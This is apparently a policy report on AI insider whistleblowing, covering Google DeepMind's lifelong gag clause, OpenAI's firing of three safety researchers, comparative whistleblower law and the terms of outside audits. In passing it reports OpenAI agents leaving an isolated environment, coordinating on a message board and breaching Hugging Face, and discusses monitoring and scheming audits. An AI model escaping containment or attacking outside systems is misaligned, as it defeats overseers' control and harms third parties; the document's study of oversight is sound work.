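More than two years after OpenAI dropped its clause, a similar one emerged in the British contracts of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC on 21 October 2026 that she had resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could not criticise the company for the rest of her life. That same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just resigned over military work, posted the clause's wording from an agreement he signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Kirsch had raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September and that, by his account, nothing changed.

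Some current employees looked at their own contracts only after hearing Liguori's interview, and found the same clause. The publicity may at first have made some of them more cautious, because a clause they had forgotten couldn't deter them. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. Two spoke anonymously to the Washington Post, and one of them suspected the clause was unenforceable and existed to intimidate people. British law already overrides such a clause for certain disclosures in the public interest, but Kirsch said the agreement didn't mention this exception.

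Google responded within ten days. On 30 October, an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new employees, whose duty not to disparage the company now ends when they leave. The company also said that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders.

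Google's changes leave the clause in existing contracts. An executive's statement is helpful evidence of what Google intends, but it may not reassure employees who want to criticise the company years from now, when its executives could be different. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current staff have asked the company to delete the clause from their contracts. Google has already written new terms for new employees, so offering them to everyone else should not be difficult.

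The case also shows that ratings based on published policies can miss clauses that companies haven't made public. AIWI cites the January 2026 edition of an AI safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which rated companies on whether their agreements leave staff free to report safety concerns. Anthropic got 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that they do, Google and OpenAI got 7, and Meta and xAI got 0. Google's British clause was not public at the time.

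### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. This case is harder to judge than the two contract disputes because OpenAI says the researchers broke rules on sensitive information but has disclosed very little about how.

All three had been pressing for more caution. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring models through their chain of thought. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, and discussed the proposal with an OpenAI board member and a senior executive. Wang had signed an open letter calling for slower development. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, then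 chief scientist at Redwood Research, for that investigation.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and, according to Balesni, named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The team found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

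#### What each side says

OpenAI's public position has been consistent but general. Its research leaders wrote that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach went beyond what they had described, according to the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The research leaders also said that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information wasn't limited to their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

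The researchers describe what OpenAI told them individually:

- Balesni says the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He says that he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it.
- Korbak says the reason was how he communicated with METR, and that OpenAI gave him no examples and nothing in writing. Talking to METR was part of his job.
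- Wang says the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed this access for work, had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and says that she reported it immediately when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

All three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside. Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

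The three wrote an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, published on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside ones. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

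#### What is undisputed and what isn't known

Neither side disputes that the three worked on safety and had contact with outside researchers, some of it authorised, or that some of them used disappearing messages. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

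Outsiders don't know what information OpenAI believes the three mishandled, who received it, whether it could have harmed anyone, or who gave The Information its story. OpenAI might have found that source, or found something else while looking for it.

### Breach or pretext?

A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. Four kinds of evidence would help to separate it from a real breach:

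| Evidence | More likely with a real breach | More likely with a pretext | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | A document names the rule, the information and the date | Reasons stay vague or change | The three say they received nothing in writing; OpenAI has given only general reasons |
| Timing | The investigation follows the discovery of a leak | It follows unwelcome criticism | It followed the leak of 1 September and months of internal criticism |
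| Treatment of comparable staff | Others who did the same were also dismissed | Others kept their jobs | OpenAI questioned other employees too; it has not said what happened to them |
| Clarity of the rule beforehand | Staff had a clear written rule that managers enforced | Managers knew about the practice and tolerated it | OpenAI calls its policies clear; the three say they followed the norms of the time |

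OpenAI's vagueness about the dismissal is weak evidence of a pretext, because many companies say little about why they dismissed someone. Suppose that 70% of companies with a good reason would stay vague, and 90% of those with a pretext would. Someone who initially thought a pretext was 50% likely should then raise that to 56%.

The lack of written reasons is somewhat more informative. Privacy can explain why OpenAI doesn't publish the details, but not why it wouldn't give them to the researchers themselves, as Balesni has publicly invited it to do. A lawyer might still advise the company against writing anything the three could use in a lawsuit.

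OpenAI has apparently given a specific reason for a dismissal before. It dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher, after he sent the board a memo about protecting the company's secrets from espionage. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays Aschenbrenner's claims that the human resources department formally warned him for sending the memo and that OpenAI told him exactly which action he was fired for.

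The timing fits either explanation. A leak gave OpenAI an obvious reason to investigate in September, and people in regular contact with outside researchers were obvious people to question. But the three were also using those contacts to press for more outside oversight. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Balesni's later account that in his last week he had asked colleagues why the company was still negotiating over auditors' access when Altman had already promised it. The security team had examined the phones about a week before the dismissals, so his question probably came too late to have prompted the investigation, but it could still have affected the decision to dismiss them.

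The reasons for Wang's dismissal are especially unclear. She says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, yet a spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have changed its reason, or it may have objected to something she did with the contents, which she says she shared with nobody.

A company can have a bad motive for dismissing someone who did break a rule. If 30 employees used Signal to talk to outside researchers and OpenAI dismissed only the three who were pressing it hardest on safety, those three would have lost their jobs for speaking out, even though they broke a rule. How OpenAI treated comparable staff is therefore probably the most useful evidence of the four, and OpenAI has nearly all of it. The company says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations, so it should be able to make the comparison.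 An independent reviewer could check the comparison without publishing any names or secrets.

The public evidence doesn't establish whether the dismissals were retaliation. Outsiders had similar difficulty judging a dismissal earlier in 2026, when OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed the release of sexual content on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false".

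### Congress, a lawsuit and the staff who remain

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November. News coverage through November mentions neither a reply from OpenAI nor a lawsuit by the researchers.

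The lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers". Balesni fits the broad definition, because he told a board member he was concerned about a danger. But a whistleblower can also break an unrelated rule, so being one doesn't settle whether OpenAI had a good reason to fire him.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach and other attacks by its agents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* doesn't mention the dismissals, but reports that California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by handing over mostly public or redacted material. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. If the case goes ahead, the state could seek internal documents and sworn testimony about what staff had warned of. That would bring out some of the evidence without an employee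 having to volunteer it.

The dismissals may have frightened other employees, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute and can report only what people chose to tell him. Liguori also described colleagues at Google who feared retaliation. These accounts suggest that the fear is real, but they don't show how common it is, and the most frightened people may be the least likely to tell anyone, even in a survey.

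After the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter calling for slower development. Many were evidently willing to disagree with their employers in public. But signing with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting a specific failure alone, and the letter came before the dismissals.

OpenAI at least partly met one of the researchers' requests in November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, although all three researchers criticised the terms. Zvi considers their request for clear rules an important early test, because OpenAI would have said it supported open dialogue whether or not it meant it. The company could name the messaging apps it approves, list what employees may never discuss with outsiders, and promise a quick written answer to anyone who asks for permission. An employee in Korbak's position would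 then know before sending a message whether he could lose his job over it.

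## Legal protection and reporting channels for insiders

An engineer at an AI company who knows about a danger may fear losing her job for reporting it. How much the law would help her depends on where she works, what her job is, what she reports and whom she tells.

The United States has no general federal law that protects private-sector whistleblowers, although Congress has protected workers in some industries, such as railways and food processing. Most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, so *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, describes section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code as the most important protection for employees of these companies. The guide predates SB 53, which added a further protection in January 2026 for safety staff at frontier developers.

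The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report wrongdoing, and Section 43J voids contract terms that would stop them from doing so.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is still a bill. It has sponsors from both parties, led by Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee supporting the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can stop by objecting, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. The bill was still pending on 5 November,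 according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 2027.

### Who can report, and what

California's Section 1102.5 covers employees in every industry. The state defines an employee as any person employed by a public or private employer, according to CSUDH, a state university, so the section excludes most independent contractors.

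SB 53 covers far fewer people. It protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A safety researcher who noticed OpenAI's agents using a message board would probably qualify, but a network engineer who noticed it while repairing a server might not.

The federal bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. The EU directive also covers job applicants, volunteers, shareholders and the staff of contractors and suppliers. British law covers employees, agency staff and many freelancers, but usually not someone who runs a business that has the developer as a client.

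The laws also differ on whether they protect reports of dangers that aren't illegal. Section 1102.5 protects an employee only if she reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of a law or regulation. SB 53 also protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which is subject to the same high threshold and short list of causes as in the law's incident-reporting rules.

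LawAI criticised this approach in an early draft of SB 53, which required more than 100 casualties. Its example was a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The final law lowered the threshold to 50 but didn't add conventional explosives to the list, so an employee who reported this danger might still be unprotected.

SB 53 also expanded the range of violations that employees can report under section 1102.5. Large developers now break the law if they don't follow their own published safety frameworks or if they mislead the public about catastrophic risk. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, points out that any employee in California can report such a violation under section 1102.5. The network engineer would therefore be protected if the company's framework promised to isolate its agents and she reported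 that the company hadn't done so.

The federal bill, which has no casualty threshold, would protect reports of AI-related violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, and a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger.

The EU directive protects reports of breaches, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly violating its wording. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a grave danger from such a model will often be a breach. British law is broader because it also protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety when nobody has broken a law, if they reasonably believe the report is in the public interest. This could include a danger to a single hospital patient.

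### How sure the person must be, and whom she can tell

These laws generally require a whistleblower to have a reasonable belief, but none requires her to be right. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) defines a reasonable belief as one that a person with similar expertise would hold in the same situation. For example, an engineer can reasonably report an escape if logs show agents using the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. She keeps her protection even if an administrator later explains that he had opened the connection on purpose.

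All five laws protect reports to a manager, within their limits on who can report and what. For reports outside the company, protection can depend on who receives them. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general and federal authorities, but not to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency, but only about violations of the law. A safety researcher who tells the Office of Emergency Services about a danger that breaks no law could therefore lack the protection she would have had if she had told the attorney general.

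The federal bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement and any member of Congress. The EU directive protects reports to national authorities and EU institutions, and British law protects reports to lawyers and to regulators on an official list. The EU directive and British law also protect some disclosures to the public, under stricter conditions.

### Proving retaliation

A company that fires someone for speaking up is unlikely to put that reason in writing. In California, the employee therefore only has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. The federal bill would adopt the same two steps.

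Suppose a company fires a researcher soon after she makes a report, and it has also found that she sent a confidential file to her personal email. The judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her for the email alone. The company would win if it only had to show that this was more likely than not. But it has to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, so it will probably lose, although courts don't attach an exact percentage to that standard.

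California also presumes retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of her report, unless the employer can show otherwise. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that Congress should add a similar presumption to the federal bill.

The EU directive requires even less of the employee, who has to show only that she made a report and suffered harm. The employer must then prove that it had other reasons for its actions. In Britain, dismissing an employee is automatically unfair only if her report was the main reason, which is harder to prove than that the report was a contributing factor.

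### What a whistleblower can recover

Under section 1102.5, an employer can owe a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, according to the law firm Shouse Law. The penalty is added to any compensation for the employee's losses, but it is too small to deter a company with billions in revenue. Gitau and colleagues propose federal fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $50 million, which is 5,000 times California's maximum per act.

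The federal bill would give a successful whistleblower her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs, but it doesn't mention shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. After a year out of work, an engineer on that pay would get about $557,000 if a court doubled only the salary, and about $1.1 million if it doubled the equity too. The law on whether equity counts as pay is unsettled, and a court recently held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages.

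Compensation also arrives late, but some laws allow earlier relief. SB 53 lets an employee ask a court for a temporary order as soon as she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has retaliated. The court must consider whether letting the retaliation stand would frighten her colleagues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. In Britain, a dismissed employee has seven days to ask a tribunal for an order that continues her pay until the full hearing, and the law sets no cap on her compensation. The federal bill has no comparable section on early court orders. Under it, an employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days.

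### Whether a contract can take the right away

Section 1102.5 prohibits any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting, but doesn't mention contracts, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*. LawAI warned that similar wording in the draft of SB 53 might not cover a confidentiality agreement with an individual employee. The final version of SB 53 fixed this by adding the word "contract", and it also stops frontier developers from using contracts to block reports under section 1102.5, but both changes benefit only safety staff.

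The EU directive doesn't let anyone sign away its protection, and the federal bill wouldn't either. The bill would also prevent an employer from forcing a whistleblower into private arbitration before she could seek help under the law. Section 43J of the British Act voids a term in a worker's agreement with her employer "in so far as" it would stop her from making a protected disclosure, but leaves the rest of the agreement in force.

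A void clause still discourages reports from people who don't know it is void, and section 43J doesn't require the agreement to mention the exception. Gitau and colleagues recommend a rule like the one in US securities law, which prohibits companies from impeding reports, even with a confidentiality agreement they never enforce. SB 53 takes the smaller step of requiring frontier developers to tell safety staff about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.

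### Four people under each law

The table assumes that each column's law applies to the person's workplace and that the federal bill has passed in its current form.

| | California, section 1102.5 | California, SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who reports a grave danger that breaks no law | No | Only safety staff, and only if the danger is catastrophic | Yes, if the company seems not to have responded appropriately | Only if the danger amounts to a breach of the AI Act's rules or purpose | Yes, if it endangers someone's health or safety |
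| Contractor hired to evaluate a model | Usually not against the developer | No | Yes if the developer pays her directly; probably not if she works for an evaluation company | Yes, for breaches | Depends on her working arrangements |
| Researcher who tells an outside safety organisation | No | No | No | Only in limited circumstances | Possibly, if strict conditions hold |
| Former employee with a lifelong clause | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, for reports to the authorities or the company | Yes, for protected reports | Yes, for protected disclosures |

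#### The employee who reports a lawful danger

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a safety test showing that a new model could carry out cyberattacks, cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, misrepresents the test results and releases the model. When they wrote, Bullock and Arnold considered it highly uncertain whether the company's conduct would break any law.

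SB 53 might not protect the employee who reports it, because tens of millions of dollars is far below the law's $1 billion threshold. She would instead need reason to think that the attacks could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The false statements could also be a violation, but only if they concerned catastrophic risk. Under the federal bill, she would only need to reasonably believe that the weak safeguards were not an appropriate response.

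In the EU, developers who sign the Code of Practice must manage the risk of cyberattacks, and they promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, even if no law has been breached. The EU Whistleblower Directive gives an insider a firmer legal claim, but only where the report concerns a breach of law, and the insider may have trouble if the company keeps the model for internal use and never puts it on the European market.

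#### The contractor who evaluates a model

An outside evaluator might discover that a developer has published only its favourable test results. The federal bill would protect a self-employed evaluator whom the developer pays. Gitau and colleagues warn that it probably wouldn't protect someone who works for an evaluation organisation, because the developer is not her employer, and that some of these organisations test models without payment.

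An early draft of SB 53 covered contractors and unpaid advisers, a scope LawAI considered close to ideal, but the final law covers only employees. Section 1102.5 prohibits an outside evaluator's employer from punishing her for reporting a violation, but it does not stop the developer from cutting off her access or asking for a different evaluator.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers the staff of contractors and treats the early cancellation of a contract as a possible form of retaliation. In Britain, a freelancer who works much like an employee has a good claim to protection. Someone employed by an evaluation company that sells its services to the developer is in a weaker position, because she is protected against retaliation by her own employer but not clearly against retaliation by the developer.

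#### The researcher who tells an outside safety organisation

Neither California law protects a researcher who gives confidential information to an outside safety organisation, even if that organisation has more technical expertise than the government. Section 1102.5 protects reports that are part of an employee's normal duties, but only if she makes them to a public body or to someone in the company who can act on them. Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill also does not protect disclosures to watchdog groups and the media.

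The EU directive protects someone who makes information public if the official channels didn't act in time, if the danger is imminent, or if a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. A private conversation with a safety organisation is neither a report to an authority nor clearly a public disclosure, so a researcher who has one might not be protected.

British law can protect an insider who reports an AI failure to someone outside her employer. She must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. She must also meet a further condition. For example, she may have already told her employer, or the failure may be exceptionally serious. A tribunal would consider whom she told, so telling an organisation that can keep the information confidential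 is safer than posting it on social media.

#### The former employee

The federal bill, the EU directive and British law all cover former workers. Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal held in 2013 that a disclosure made after the job ends can qualify. California's texts don't specify whether they cover former employees. If a former employee signed a clause restricting disclosures while working as a safety researcher at a frontier developer, SB 53 arguably prohibits the company from enforcing it against a report to the attorney general.

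Even where the law cancels a lifelong ban on criticising the company, it doesn't give an insider a general right to criticise it. She could tell a British regulator that a medical product is endangering patients. If she wrote in a newspaper that the company should refuse military contracts, section 43J would help only if the article disclosed information about a qualifying kind of wrongdoing and she met the conditions for going public. She can safely publish opinions that reveal no wrongdoing only if the company changes the contract or promises not to enforce it, as Google has done.

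### Where a report goes, and how quickly

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and violations. Employees need only believe in good faith that their information reveals a danger or violation. The company must update the employee who made the report every month, and must show the reports and its responses to directors and senior officers at least every three months. It doesn't have to show a report to a director or officer accused in it.

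This exception covers officers and directors, but not a test manager who is neither. The law also lets the company's own executives or lawyers run the channel. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board run it instead and that employees be able to use it to write to the board directly.

Anonymity is weakest when few people know about a problem. If only four people saw the agents' message board, a manager who reads a detailed description of it has four suspects. The reporter could leave out details that only she knew, but investigators would then have less to check. It would help if investigators could send questions to an anonymous mailbox, because she could decide later how much more to reveal.

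California's attorney general runs a telephone hotline for whistleblowers, which safety staff can use for reports under SB 53. The state must keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review. The attorney general can pass reports on to other parts of government, but the public can't obtain them through a records request. From January 2027, the attorney general must also produce an annual summary that doesn't identify anyone.

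In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act directly to its AI Office. People can report in any official EU language and stay anonymous while receiving questions and updates through an encrypted mailbox, so the office can investigate without telling the company who contacted it. For the tool's first eight months, the EU Whistleblower Directive didn't protect people who used it to report breaches of the Act. It now does, and it covers reports to EU institutions on the same terms as reports to national authorities.

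The directive requires national authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give substantive feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. These deadlines don't clearly apply to the AI Office.

In the OpenAI incident, a team noticed agents using the internet around 26 May 2026. If a team member had reported this anonymously that day, SB 53 would have required a first update by about 26 June, but the directors might not have seen the report until late August. A European authority on the three-month schedule would have had until 26 August to give feedback, 46 days after the breach of Hugging Face began.

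These are maximum times, and someone who recognised the danger could have acted on the first day. But none of these channels requires anyone to stop a dangerous test during an investigation. They are better suited to a danger that develops over months, such as a plan to release a model with inadequate safeguards. If agents are already on the internet, the employee needs to reach someone who can switch them off that day.

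#### Help before making a report

An employee can lose her legal protection by reporting to the wrong recipient, and a lawyer can help her avoid this. Kodama and Chen recommend consulting one before making any report, even an internal one, and note that many whistleblowing lawyers offer free consultations. They suggest finding a lawyer through the AI Whistleblower Initiative's Contact Hub or a list of support organisations from the US House of Representatives.

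The initiative also offers grants for legal defence and a service called Third Opinion. An employee who isn't sure whether a test result is dangerous can use it to put questions anonymously to independent experts she helps choose, without telling her managers. This could prevent some unfounded reports and encourage justified ones. The experts can't inspect the company's systems, so their answer depends on how well she can describe the problem without revealing confidential information.

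### Gaps in the federal bill

The Institute for Law & AI and the AI Whistleblower Initiative both support the federal bill but differ over how much it needs to change. Bullock and Arnold conclude that it includes almost everything they recommended. Gitau and colleagues see a serious weakness in its wording about a failure "to appropriately respond". An employee might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite any response, however superficial, in its defence.

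The reasonable-belief standard reduces this problem, because an employee wouldn't have to prove that the company's response was inadequate. But if she discovers a danger in the morning and tells her manager that afternoon, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it could argue that there was no inadequate response to report. The bill might then give her less protection if she reports promptly than if she waits. Removing the phrase would solve this, and "substantial and specific danger" would still exclude trivial complaints.

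Gitau and colleagues also want to protect employees whose visas depend on the company. An engineer on an H-1B visa could lose her right to stay in the country soon after losing her job, long before she could win a case. They propose letting her stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her complaint is pending.

Another problem is that the bill covers only violations of federal law, while most duties specific to AI developers come from state law. An employee who reported that her company had ignored its own safety framework, for example, would be reporting a violation of California law. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition argued that the bill can fulfil its potential only if there are meaningful AI laws behind it. The coalition was objecting to earlier proposals for Congress to override state AI laws, but the FRONTIER Act raises the same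 question. If Congress replaced the state laws with equivalent federal duties, the whistleblower bill would cover more violations than it does now. If it removed the state laws without replacing them, employees in California would have fewer violations to report under section 1102.5.

Proposals for stronger protection differ on whether to cover public disclosure. Gitau and three colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, would protect an employee who goes public after official channels have failed, or when the danger is imminent and serious. In a separate document, also from July 2026, Ganz and Koch don't recommend this for American laws because it would be unprecedented there. The difference seems to be about what American legislators would accept, since Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects such disclosures.

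### Unfounded claims and trade secrets

Employers may worry that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work will make a report to protect her job. A 90-day presumption of retaliation would make this more tempting. But the presumption only requires the company to explain why it fired her, and a company that recorded the poor work before the report can usually do so. SB 53 also states that a temporary court order doesn't prevent the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct.

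Other reports will be sincere but wrong. Investigating them takes time, and officials without technical knowledge may struggle to tell a misunderstood test result from a real danger. Ganz and Koch therefore want agencies that receive these reports to have access to AI experts. Holding employees to a higher standard of proof would reduce mistaken reports but also discourage people who have seen only part of a real problem. The EU directive instead requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, not for those who make honest mistakes.

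There is some evidence that the useful reports justify this effort. Ganz and Koch cite research from other industries in which whistleblowers uncovered 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers by 2025, according to Bullock and Arnold. However, fraud is a different kind of problem from a dangerous model, and the commission pays rewards that the AI bill doesn't offer.

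The risk to trade secrets is a harder objection to answer. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a competitor's employee and obtain the competitor's model weights with no legal consequences. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. Limiting protection to confidential reports within the company or to the government largely answers both concerns, and California's laws and the federal bill both do this.

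A 2016 federal law gives an employee immunity if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. LawAI points out that this immunity doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. The whistleblower bill would protect only a "lawful act" of reporting, so a company could argue that it doesn't protect someone who reveals a trade secret to report such a danger. To prevent this, Congress could extend the 2016 immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers. A safety researcher could then show test results to a regulator without risking a lawsuit, but she still couldn't give them to a competitor.

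## Independent audits and who decides what they may publish

An audit can bring evidence out of a company without an employee risking her job. Auditors enter with the company's permission, examine what it shows them and report under their own names. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists confirming safety claims and protecting against blind spots among the benefits. But the company can attach conditions to its permission, and these affect what the auditors find and what they can publish.

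### Where a developer can limit an audit

An audit is independent to the extent that the company under examination can't control the result. Suppose the maker of a sepsis model invites a team to audit it. The maker could influence the outcome at eight points without asking anyone to lie:

- Choice of auditor: it can pick a team that was friendly last time, or reject individual members.
- Payment: a team that depends on the fee has a reason not to offend the maker.
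- Scope: it can ask about the model's accuracy and leave out whether nurses respond to the alerts.
- Dates: it can offer records from a good year.
- Access: it can hand over the scores without the medical records, or choose which staff the auditors meet.
- Review of the text: it can insist on approving the report.
- Redaction: it can remove the evidence for a criticism and leave the criticism standing, which then looks unsupported.
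- Renewal: it can decline to invite the team back.

The best-known threat to an auditor's independence is being paid by the company it audits. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, had earned about $25 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and $27 million for other work. METR avoids this problem by not taking payment for its assessments. But an unpaid auditor still needs companies to give it access, and can worry that they won't do so again. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected some of its judgement calls.

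### Levels of access and assurance

An auditor with black-box access to a model can only send requests and read the answers, as any customer can. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations, so the auditor can look for signs of behaviour that the answers don't reveal. Grey-box access is between the two and may include the raw chain of thought or a version of the model without its usual safeguards. OpenAI wants assessors to have grey-box access when they test whether people can get around its safeguards, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

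Even with white-box access to a model, an auditor learns little about the people who run it. To find out whether staff ignored an alert, the auditor needs the alert, the messages about it and a chance to interview whoever was on call.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which also proposes conditions for protecting outside researchers, sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

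When a company claims to monitor everything its agents do, an auditor would learn more by drawing her own random sample of 500 sessions from the logs than by checking that a written description of the monitoring makes sense. If 1% of the sessions had gone unmonitored, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. But the company might have left those sessions out of the logs, so she would also need a record that it can't edit, such as a cloud provider's count of the computing time used.

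### The terms of recent audits

Recent audits of AI developers have differed a great deal in their terms, even when the auditor and the company were the same.

| Audit | Scope and dates | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | One model, mainly its capabilities | The model, its raw chain of thought and written answers from OpenAI | OpenAI had to approve the post |
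| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, 16 February to 16 March | Each company's most capable internal models and a range of private information | Companies approved the use of private facts but not the report, and could withdraw silently |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face breach, August 2026 | Agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July; six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board | OpenAI could redact; the auditors could state whether this mattered |
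| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | 61-page private report, broad public summary; the auditors could not disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Work inside the company | "Employee-like access" | The label doesn't settle this |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Four months; whether models could secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
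| METR at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Publication after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |
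| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

#### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

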